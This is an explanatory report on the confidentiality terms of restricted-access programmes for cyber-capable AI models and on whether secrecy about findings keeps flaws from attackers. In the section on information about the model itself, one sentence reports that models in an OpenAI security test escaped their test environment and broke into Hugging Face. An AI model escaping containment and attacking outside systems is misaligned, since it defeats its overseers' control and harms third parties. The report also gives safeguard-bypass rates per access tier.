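# Confidentiality and information sharing in restricted access programmes for dual-use AI

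## What are restricted access programmes, and what do their partners learn?

In a restricted access programme, an AI developer gives a model, or a version of a model with fewer safeguards, only to users it has vetted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run such programmes for models that excel at finding flaws in software. These models are dual-use because the skill that helps a company repair its systems also helps a criminal break into them. The developers therefore admit partners, which are organisations they trust to work on defence, and leave everyone else with more limited versions. Partners accept a contract, which may contain a confidentiality clause limiting what they may tell others.

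Suppose a large hospital is a partner. It runs the model over its systems, and the model finds a serious flaw in the open-source software the hospital uses to view X-rays and scans. A small hospital runs the same software but has no access to the model. If a clause makes everything learned in the programme confidential, the large hospital is not allowed to warn the small one unless the clause has an exception for security warnings. But a warning can leak, and until someone fixes the software, anyone who has the warning knows where to attack.

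Google reported in September 2026 that early testing of its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw could expose sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Paubox's *CISA warns flaw could crash medical imaging systems* describes a separate flaw in an open-source library used in many medical imaging products, which could let an attacker crash a hospital's imaging system with a doctored image file.

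### From discovery to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. When the large hospital's model first reports one in the imaging software, the flaw is a zero-day, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) defines as a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers.

The hospital's security staff must then check that the flaw is real. The usual proof is an exploit, meaning code or a method that uses the vulnerability to break into or damage a system. Here it might be an image file that crashes the viewer. A working exploit convinces the maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software, but an attacker could use it just as well. Developers have trouble telling the two uses apart from the outside. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could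 come from someone repairing a product or preparing to attack one.

The hospital then tells the maintainer privately. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, or responsible disclosure. The public learns of the vulnerability later, after a deadline passes or the maintainer releases a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. Until then, everyone who knows about it observes an embargo, agreeing not to make it public. OpenAI privately told Google when its restricted model GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed one of them as CVE-2026-15903, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. In April 2026, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the details of many unpatched flaws. A hash is a short string computed from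 a text that does not reveal the text. When Anthropic releases the details, they will match the hashes, which will prove what it knew when it published them.

The label on the Chrome flaw is a CVE identifier, a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Each number has a public record. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is a typical record. It describes a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI tool and lists the affected versions, with severity scores of 10.0 under version 4 of the scoring system and 7.8 under version 3. Defenders need these facts to know whether they are at risk, but attackers can read them too.

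Even then, the small hospital remains exposed until someone installs the patch. In July 2026 the health sector's information sharing and analysis centre, through which firms in the sector exchange security warnings, passed on an alert about two critical flaws in BeyondTrust's remote access software (H-ISAC, 2026). BeyondTrust had secured its cloud customers by 21 April, but customers who ran the software on their own machines had to install the fix by hand. The monitoring group Shadowserver was tracking nearly 2,000 exposed copies online. In the American Hospital Association's notice *NIST says critical vulnerability found in 7-Zip archiving software*, an adviser warned that there was no automatic patch for a critical flaw in 7-Zip, a free archiving program. Patching an imaging library takes longer still, because the company that built it into a product has to adopt the patch before the hospital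 can.

A confidentiality clause can outlast the embargo, which ends when the patch is released or the deadline passes. If the clause is broad, it can still prevent the large hospital from making a helpful phone call to the small hospital when the patch is out but the small hospital has not installed it.

### The programmes and their admission rules

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, which made roughly 50 partners. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries and sectors such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150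 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access.

Admission depended on how much damage an attack could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements. The small hospital fails the first test, however good its security is.

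Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its ordinary models for vetted security teams. On 6 October 2026 it combined the two into one programme with three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing's partners moved to the top tier and needed no new review for the models they already had. The October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, says their access to those models continues under their existing terms. So the Glasswing contracts still matter, including Anthropic's May 2026 change that let partners share more.

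OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing started. The pilot relied on identity checks and had an invitation-only level for more capable or more permissive models. In April, OpenAI widened it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported. OpenAI launched Daybreak, the programme's current name, in May and announced two tiers, Blue and Red, in August, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026). Even organisations already in Red need separate approval for the newest restricted model, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

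Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced it on 2 September, after a smaller pilot for governments and trusted partners in July. Fairwind has more than 650 partners, according to Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*. Google has since given Fairwind partners first access to its strongest general models, Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September and Gemini 4 Carbon a month later (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Microsoft is a Glasswing partner, and its Foundry platform is one of the ways customers access Anthropic's models.

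A red team is a group that attacks systems with the owner's permission to test them. Its simulated attacks are called penetration testing.

| Programme and tier | Who may join | Main permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
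| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews each with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, checking of vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with rare exceptions | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research |
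| Google, Fairwind | Government agencies, national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, core technology platforms | Finding and patching flaws, by internal security teams |

Applicants must prove their identity and show how well they protect their accounts. OpenAI asks individuals for an identity check and a physical security key. Anthropic promises a decision on Defense Access within about two days and will tighten that tier's login rules from 15 December, according to the current version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can watch for misuse. Anthropic may turn an organisation away because of its legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, or a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police.

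A partner's tier greatly affects what it can find out. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each, with the safeguards set for different levels of access. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, while four attempts succeeded under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, makes even less difference on the riskiest work. In OpenAI's own test of requests for such things as chained exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with standard safeguards and 2 per cent through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95 per cent. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* notes that some security researchers complain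 Blue leaves them worse equipped than attackers who strip the guardrails from freely downloadable models.

Organisations can also receive a restricted model's output without using the model themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting security companies build Claude Mythos 5 into their products. Customers get patches or alerts but cannot prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the risk of misuse as much lower in this arrangement. In October Anthropic (2026) added free, regular scans for open-source projects. The small hospital might well get its warning in one of these ways if its supplier or the maintainer of the imaging software has signed up.

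### Five kinds of information

A partner can learn about the model itself, methods and tools, flaws in its own code, and flaws in other people's code. A confidentiality clause may cover any of these, as well as the fact that the partner is taking part. The reasons for secrecy and its drawbacks differ for each kind of information.

Developers have often not kept participation secret. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants in April, including Citi, Cloudflare and Goldman Sachs. In August, the trade press reported the security company ArmorCode's admission to Anthropic's verification programme, in Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026). Discretion still has some value, because thieves can use a public list of members to choose which accounts to steal.

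When a partner finds flaws in its own code, it can write the patch, choose when to release it and tell its customers. Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities in their systems by July. Some of the effect is visible to outsiders, as one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. A confidentiality clause covering these flaws stops a company from discussing weaknesses in its own products, which few companies want to do anyway. Customers who run the product on their own machines have the most to lose from silence, because they have to decide how urgently to update.

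The small hospital is exposed to flaws in other people's code. A partner that finds such a flaw cannot repair the software for everyone, so the finding does little good until the partner tells the maintainer. Anthropic's rules allow this by treating coordinated disclosure that a member does independently as ordinary internal use, whereas security work for a client needs further approval. But permission to tell a maintainer is much narrower than permission to tell other users of the software, such as the small hospital.

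Methods and tools include the prompts that work, the software that partners use to direct a model's search, and ways of sorting real flaws from false reports. Anthropic said in June that Glasswing partners were already exchanging practices, and it offered trusted security teams the tools it had built for those partners on request. A finding loses most of its value to an attacker once every user has installed the patch, but anyone who has a good method can keep finding new flaws with it, and the method may work on models that anyone can use.

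The last kind, observations about the model itself, covers what it can do, how often it is wrong, what it refuses, how its safeguards fail and whether it stays within the task. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes to study its capabilities and safeguards. An ordinary partner may notice the same things while using the model for its own work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own security tests had escaped the test environment, and they had gone on to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. A partner that saw a model do something similar would have information of interest to regulators and every other user, but the developer would have commercial as well as security reasons to want it kept confidential. A count of how often the model strayed from its task would give attackers very little help, unlike a method for getting round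 its safeguards.

In their public statements about sharing, the developers do not distinguish between these kinds of information. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic expected partners to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", which leaves the contracts to determine how much they can share. OpenAI wrote in April that it wanted participants to "share what they discover". A single message can contain one kind of information or several. The large hospital could send the small one the name of the imaging software, the affected versions and the setting to switch off until a patch arrives, and leave out the exploit, the prompts and the model. A confidentiality clause that covers everything learned in the programme would forbid even that message.

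## What have the programmes' contracts let partners disclose?

For the first five weeks of Project Glasswing, confidentiality terms by most accounts kept partners from sharing their findings outside the programme. Anthropic loosened those terms in May 2026, while a member of the US Congress was calling for the change. Neither the original nor the revised agreements appear to be public, so outsiders know them only from what Anthropic, the congressman and the press have said. OpenAI prints the special terms of its own programme on the application form, so they are easier to check.

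### The launch terms

When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, it promised to "share what we learn so the whole industry can benefit". It also committed to publishing a report within 90 days, by 6 July, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Anthropic's web page for the programme, *Claude Project Glasswing*, lists eleven launch partners but gives no confidentiality terms.

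Journalists had to infer the rules. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reasoned that if Anthropic was going to share the findings, the partners could not publish them. Quartz reported that partners had to keep findings inside the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* said in one place that each partner kept its findings within its own organisation, and in another that partners shared them only with each other and Anthropic. The second version is more likely, because Anthropic had said from the start that it expected partners to share with each other.

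Some partners have still made findings public. On 21 April Mozilla released a Firefox update that patched 271 vulnerabilities it had found with Mythos. On 13 May Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in a single advisory, compared with its usual monthly total of fewer than five, American Banker reported. Both companies publicly credited the model. But these flaws were in their own products, and a company would find it hard to release a security update without telling customers what it is for.

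The evidence conflicts on when partners could share flaws in other people's software. American Banker described the May change as the first time JPMorganChase could formally pass Mythos findings to community and regional banks. Quartz had already reported that these smaller banks were receiving findings from larger banks with access. Both accounts could be right if the earlier sharing was informal, or if the larger banks told smaller ones what to fix without saying how they knew.

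It is also unclear who was supposed to tell open-source maintainers about flaws in their software. Anthropic invited partners to scan open-source systems as well as their own, and many of the maintainers who would have to fix those systems were outside the programme. If findings went to Anthropic first, as The Next Web described, Anthropic would have had to pass them on, and ITPro pointed out that this could have become a bottleneck as the number of flaws grew.

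### Representative Gottheimer's letter

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he wrote that, as he understood it, Anthropic had made participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that stopped them from telling any other organisation about critical vulnerabilities they found. His office's press release of 18 May, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), includes the full letter.

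He asked Anthropic to nullify that part of the NDA and let participants share their findings immediately with "other trusted industry partners". He accepted that recipients should go through "an appropriate vetting process", and he did not ask for findings to be made public. For example, he said a large utility or hospital with access to Mythos should be able to tell smaller organisations using similar software what the model had exposed. He argued that many of those organisations would never get access to Mythos or could not afford to use it.

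Gottheimer also addressed the other leading developers. He named OpenAI, writing that participants in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme must be free to responsibly share "serious vulnerabilities, exploit paths, or misuse risks". This goes further than his request to Anthropic. An exploit path is the series of steps an attacker takes to get from a flaw to a break-in, and a misuse risk may concern the AI model itself. He added that no frontier developer should use a contract to impede the disclosure of critical risks, including to the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. He copied the letter to the chief executives of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to senior officials including the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the CIA and the National Security Agency.

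### The permissions of May 2026

The Wall Street Journal first reported Anthropic's change on the same day, 18 May, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The most detailed account is a Reuters report, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). The week before, Anthropic had begun telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement in Glasswing. They could also share findings, best practices, tools and code developed through the programme. Partners may share these with open-source maintainers, security staff at other firms, industry groups, regulators and other parts of government, journalists or anyone else.

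Partners may share at their discretion, subject to responsible-disclosure norms. Gottheimer had asked for permission to tell trusted organisations after vetting, and Anthropic allowed a much wider range of recipients. But neither the letter nor the new terms require anyone to share. The large hospital in the earlier example may now warn the small one, or decide that a warning is not worth the effort.

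Gottheimer's press release describes the change more narrowly, as exceptions for sharing "urgent cyber threats with trusted partners and relevant stakeholders", which might leave routine findings confidential. Reuters' longer list is probably more reliable, because Reuters attributes it to Anthropic, which wrote the terms.

The condition about norms is vague because coordinated disclosure gives little guidance on when one user of the software may warn another. The Next Web takes the norms to include reasonable time for patching and restraint with details that attackers could use. If the large hospital had to wait until the maintainer published the flaw, which can take 90 days under Anthropic's policy, its warning would add little. Anthropic's statement suggests that partners need not wait that long. Its spokesperson told Babu that the company supports sharing with firms outside Glasswing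 "to triage vulnerabilities", and security teams usually triage flaws (sort them by urgency) before a patch exists.

The list does not include observations about the model itself. ITPro reported that partners could publish flaws they spotted "in the AI model", but Anthropic's statement was about vulnerabilities that partners find with the model. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, did publish an assessment of Mythos Preview that week. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Cloudflare found that the model could link several minor bugs into a serious attack, but warned of many false positives (reported flaws that are not real), especially in C and C++ code.

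Anthropic's own update on the programme, published on 22 May, reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, with a false positive rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than that of human testers. The two accounts are compatible, but Anthropic's does not mention the trouble with C and C++. Knowing about that trouble helps a security team decide how far to trust the model's reports, and the information came from a partner that was free to publish its own findings.

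The update does not mention the change in the contracts. It gives the partners' findings mostly as totals, because Anthropic thought full details would still put users at risk. It shares more about methods. The tools available to security teams included written instructions that Anthropic and its partners had developed for the model, along with software that maps a codebase, directs several copies of the model to scan it, and sorts the results. Cisco, another partner, had published the specification for a system similar to the one it uses.

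### What is in dispute

Gottheimer and much of the press referred to an NDA. Anthropic replied that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that the confidentiality protections were part of the agreements partners signed. The difference is only one of form, since a confidentiality clause in an access agreement binds a partner as firmly as a separate NDA would. Anthropic has not denied that the agreements restricted sharing. Without such restrictions, it would have had no reason to tell partners in May what they were now permitted to do. American Banker's report that the change "drops" an NDA probably overstates it, since Anthropic said it had "adapted" the protections, which implies that some remain.

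It is less clear who wanted the restrictions. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic made users sign agreements not to share findings. Anthropic says partners asked for protection because they were about to hand over sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. The press accounts of this request rely on Anthropic's word. The explanation is plausible, but it accounts for only part of the restriction, because a company worried about its own flaws needs Anthropic and the other partners to keep quiet about them and has no need for a clause that also stops it from discussing them.

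The letter's influence is also uncertain. Gottheimer's office describes Anthropic's announcement as following his letter. Quartz and Computing both report that he sent the letter on Monday 18 May, by which time Anthropic had already begun telling partners about the change. The letter could have influenced that decision only if Anthropic knew beforehand that it was coming. Anthropic also faced other pressure. The Next Web reported that financial regulators had been asking privately for findings to move beyond the programme, and Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, at the request of the Bank of England's governor. The letter may well have brought the change to public attention, but there is no good evidence that it caused the change.

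### OpenAI's terms

Organisations that apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak, accept a Participant Addendum on top of their main contract. The addendum has no confidentiality clause, but several of its sections affect what a partner can tell others.

Section 3 prohibits "cyber abuse", which includes unauthorised access, theft of passwords and denial-of-service attacks. It exempts legitimate work, including responsible disclosure, unless that work enables real-world harm, targets live systems without authorisation or provides "actionable assistance for abuse". The section therefore allows a partner to report a flaw privately to a maintainer, but may not allow it to publish a working exploit before the patch. This could conflict with Gottheimer's request that OpenAI's partners be free to share exploit paths. Although the exemption means that responsible disclosure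 does not count as abuse, it does not override a confidentiality clause elsewhere in the contract.

Under section 4, partners may not give outsiders their login details, or share or sell access to the model's capabilities, without OpenAI's written consent. The section limits who can use the model but does not address what partners may say about the results. The large hospital could not let the small one run a scan through its account, but this section would not stop it from passing on what its own scan had found. Tools are a harder case, because if the large hospital built a scanner on top of the model and let the small one use it, it would be sharing access to the model's capabilities.

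The remaining sections give a partner reasons to be careful. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund if it considers this necessary for the security of its services or business, and may make continued access depend on new restrictions. If use of a partner's access breaches the addendum, the partner must cover any resulting third-party claims, and the main contract's limits on its liability do not apply. A hospital's lawyers could reasonably advise against sending a warning if they are unsure whether it contains too much detail.

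Government users accept further terms, which restrict the model to approved government work and exclude "downstream third-party use". These terms, too, cover use of the model, so an agency that found a flaw during approved work could probably warn a hospital about it, but might not be allowed to use the model to examine the hospital's systems.

The rule on confidentiality has to come from the main contract, which is not the same for every partner. The standard Services Agreement applies unless the customer has signed its own enterprise agreement or gets the model through Amazon's Bedrock platform. Two Daybreak partners could therefore have different rights to share the same finding.

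In the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement, OpenAI and the customer each promise not to pass the other's confidential information to third parties. Confidential information means business, technical or financial information that one side discloses to the other, if the discloser labels it confidential or the recipient should realise that it is. The definition expressly includes the customer's prompts and the model's outputs. The current wording may differ, because a new version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

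That last part probably does not ban customers from sharing findings. The duty of secrecy falls on whichever side receives information from the other, and the agreement makes the customer the owner of all output. ConductAtlas found the same ownership rule in the version in force in August 2026. The natural reading is that OpenAI must keep the customer's findings secret, while the customer can do what it likes with them. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI "discloses" an output whenever its model produces one, because the definition does not specify whose confidential information the outputs are. The ownership rule makes that argument weak, but OpenAI could remove the doubt with a one-sentence clarification.

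The clause clearly covers what OpenAI tells a partner in confidence, such as test results for an unreleased model. It exempts information that is already public, that the partner already knew or developed independently, or that the law requires the partner to disclose. It is less clear whether the clause covers what a partner notices about the model while using it, since nobody disclosed that information to the partner. The agreement also prohibits reverse engineering and bypassing safety measures, so a partner that deliberately tests the safeguards may be in breach before it reports anything.

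The May 2025 agreement plainly restricts only one kind of information, the fact that a partner participates. Neither side may make a public statement about the relationship without written permission each time. The participants that OpenAI named in April 2026 presumably consented. The rule could also complicate a public security notice that credits OpenAI's model with finding the flaw. It would not prevent a private call to another hospital, because that is not a public statement.

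If a partner misreads the confidentiality clause and breaches it, OpenAI could seek a court order against the partner and claim for indirect losses such as lost profits, which the agreement excludes for most other breaches.

### Anthropic's terms for verified users

Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accept its terms in an online portal and can download a copy. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* commit the company only to showing customers any additional programme terms before they get access. The programme's terms do not appear to be public, and neither does the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, which members must accept before they do security work for clients. Outsiders can read the help pages, the standard commercial contract and the occasional message that a member has posted.

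One such message is Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent in September, before Anthropic introduced the three tiers. It limits the member to the uses described in the application, which remain subject to Anthropic's usage policy and ongoing monitoring. It sets no rule on confidentiality, but it unblocks work on bug bounties, payments that outsiders can collect only by reporting flaws to the companies that offer them.

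Anthropic's help pages divide members' work into internal and external use. Internal use includes bug bounties and independent coordinated disclosure, but only "within the program's rules". Those rules are presumably in the unpublished terms. External use means security work for customers, and members who do it without approval can lose their place in the programme.

If the large hospital finds a flaw in its own copy of the imaging software and reports it to the maintainer, that is internal use. Scanning the small hospital's systems as a service is external use. A free warning to the small hospital about software they both run fits neither description well, because the small hospital is neither a customer nor the maintainer. The help pages do not forbid the warning, and a reasonable member would probably give it, but a cautious one might ask Anthropic first.

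In a managed service, where a member's staff run the model on a client's systems, the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic gives a findings report and patched code as examples. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic has not published a similar rule for warnings to maintainers or other organisations. A member is safer describing the flaw in its own words than forwarding the model's full answer.

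Anthropic's standard contract, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, is clearer than OpenAI's. Customers own the outputs, which the contract explicitly treats as their confidential information. They must check that outputs are suitable "before using or sharing" them, so Anthropic evidently expects some sharing. Anthropic may name its customers publicly unless they opt out, and the contract does not ban customers from naming Anthropic. Cycode, a software security company, has announced that it belongs to the programme. The confidentiality duties continue after the contract ends, whereas OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not list its confidentiality section among those that survive.

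Under this standard contract alone, Glasswing partners would not have needed permission to share their own findings. Either their agreements contained stricter terms, or the partners read ordinary contract language very cautiously. Anthropic's statement that protections "were built into agreements partners signed" suggests that the terms were stricter. The Cyber Verification Program's unpublished terms could also be stricter than the standard contract, so the standard contract does not establish what the program's members may share.

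Members who use Claude through Google Cloud must also accept its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which lets Google keep prompts and outputs for up to 60 days and review them for misuse. The addendum does not restrict what customers tell others, and Google Cloud refers customers to their agreement with Anthropic for the rules on using Claude.

Since October, former Glasswing partners may have been bound by their old terms when using older models and by the Cyber Verification Program's terms when using newer ones, such as Claude Mythos 5.1. A partner that uses an older model to find a flaw can rely on the May 2026 permissions to warn others, but if it finds the same flaw with a newer model, its right to do so depends on the Program's terms, which outsiders cannot read.

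The table compares the programmes by kind of information. "Unstated" means the public terms and statements do not settle the point. The column for Glasswing before May relies on press accounts, and the column for OpenAI combines the addendum with the May 2025 agreement.

| Kind of information | Glasswing before May 2026 | Glasswing since May 2026 | Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI Trusted Access (Daybreak) |
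|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Apparently barred, except for partners Anthropic had named | Allowed | Unstated, but members announce it | Public statements barred without written permission |
| Flaws in the partner's own code | Reportedly barred, but some partners published theirs | Allowed, under responsible-disclosure norms | Unstated in programme rules; the standard contract allows it | Probably allowed, as the customer owns the output |
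| Flaws in other people's code | Reportedly barred outside the programme; unclear for maintainers | Allowed, to maintainers and other users | Allowed to maintainers; unstated for other users | Responsible disclosure allowed; unstated for other users |
| Methods and tools | Sharing among partners expected; reportedly barred outside | Allowed | Unstated; clients may not see raw output | Unstated; sharing access to the model barred |
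| The model itself | Unstated | Unstated, but Cloudflare published an assessment | Unstated | Barred if OpenAI supplied it in confidence; otherwise unstated |

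## Does confidentiality keep findings from attackers?

Confidentiality protects a finding best when the flaw has no patch and nobody else is likely to discover it. In 2026 others seem more likely to discover the same flaw than they used to be, because separate teams using AI have been reporting the same flaws within days or weeks of each other. Once a patch is public, confidentiality protects much less, since attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Sharing general lessons about defence helps attackers least.

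### Leaks before a patch exists

Suppose the large hospital's model finds a serious flaw in the imaging software, and the maintainer needs three months to fix it. Every organisation the hospital warns in the meantime adds to the risk of a leak. If each recipient had, for illustration, an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent with 50 recipients and about 87 per cent with 200.

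A warning can leak even if every recipient is careful about whom they tell, because an intruder may already be reading a recipient's email. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the break-ins Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, intruders typically went unnoticed for 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases.

The warning can help an attacker even without technical details. If it names the imaging software and the setting to switch off, an attacker can learn which product to examine and roughly where to start. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security asked in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* how outsiders can know which organisations have the same vulnerability. A partner that does not know whom to warn may tell many organisations that have no use for the information.

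A 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, summarised in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), provides some of the strongest quantitative evidence for confidentiality. Using data from 11 million computers, the study identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. But some attackers had already been using the flaws for an average of 312 days. Secrecy had held back other attackers without stopping those who already knew. The study included only flaws that attackers were already using before disclosure, so it cannot show how often secrecy succeeds.

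Secrecy also has to last until the flaw is fixed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the US standards institute NIST, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Open-source maintainers who receive reports in bulk often take longer. By early November 2026, maintainers had fixed 5 per cent of the 3,216 findings that Anthropic had sent them directly.

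### Rediscovery

Confidentiality can protect a flaw only from attackers who would not have found it themselves. Rediscovery is the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else. A contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a public mailing list about open-source security, explained that a friendly second finder sends the maintainer a duplicate report, while a hostile one starts an attack when everyone else is still observing the embargo.

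The best-known estimates date from 2017. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws each year. At that rate, outsiders would find fewer than 2 in 100 flaws during a 100-day embargo. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in the Harvard report *Taking Stock*, examined public records of more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent a year.

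The estimates differ largely because the studies examined different kinds of flaws. RAND studied exploits that their owners had kept secret, and it could count a rediscovery only if the flaw later became public. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate reports about popular products such as web browsers, where many people search the same code and companies often pay them for what they find. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody. Both predate AI models that can find flaws without human help.

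In the spring of 2026, however, maintainers described receiving more than one report of the same flaw. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. The Linux kernel developer Greg KH (2026) saw different groups report the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba had been reported more than once. One contributor, ROI AI (2026), disagreed, having sent about a dozen reports to a major project without anyone yet calling one a duplicate.

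These are a few people's impressions, and Bagnall's figure of a third cannot be compared directly with the 2017 rates because it covers no fixed period. Friendly researchers may also concentrate on the same well-known projects while attackers search elsewhere. Still, the maintainers were describing reports from separate groups about real software, which is close to the information a partner needs when deciding whether to stay silent.

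Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, the language that runs many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Either the attackers found the flaw independently or someone leaked it, so the case supports both the worry about leaks and the doubt that secrecy keeps flaws from attackers.

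Two experiments tested whether other models can find flaws that AI has already found. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 published flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. They gave ten cheap models the vulnerable code and told them which files to examine, but withheld all descriptions of the flaws. The best model found 65 of the 95, and all the models together found 85. In the main test, the median model found 81 per cent of the JavaScript flaws but only 31 per cent of those in C, the language of much operating-system code.

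David and Gervais (2026) reported a much lower success rate in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They chose six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, all in operating systems or video software, and gave three models three attempts at each. Only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded, five of them by GPT-5.5, although the models were again told which files to search.

HoF-Bench overstates how often models would find these flaws unaided, because an attacker would first have to pick the right files out of a large codebase. AISLE employees also wrote it, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that cheap models can do this work. The test by David and Gervais probably understates what a determined attacker could do. It allowed 15 minutes for each stage, and the identifier given for its Claude model belongs to a version from May 2025, not to the newer Opus 4.7 that the paper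 names.

The experiments are also relevant to leaks, because a model told which file to search is in roughly the position of an attacker who has read a warning naming the faulty component. With that hint, the best cheap models found most of the flaws in HoF-Bench, while the frontier models that David and Gervais tested seldom found the flaws in their test. Neither test included attempts without the hint, so the results do not show how much difference it made.

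### Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the number of entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of findings rose from 2 in early September to about 1,650 in early November, out of 37,966 findings. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first.

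Anthropic (2026) marks a ledger entry as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicate count does not show how often outsiders found a bug first. The "withdrawn" category covers findings that duplicate an issue already known elsewhere, but it also includes retracted findings and entries whose details have changed. The 419 withdrawn entries therefore do not show how often outsiders were first either.

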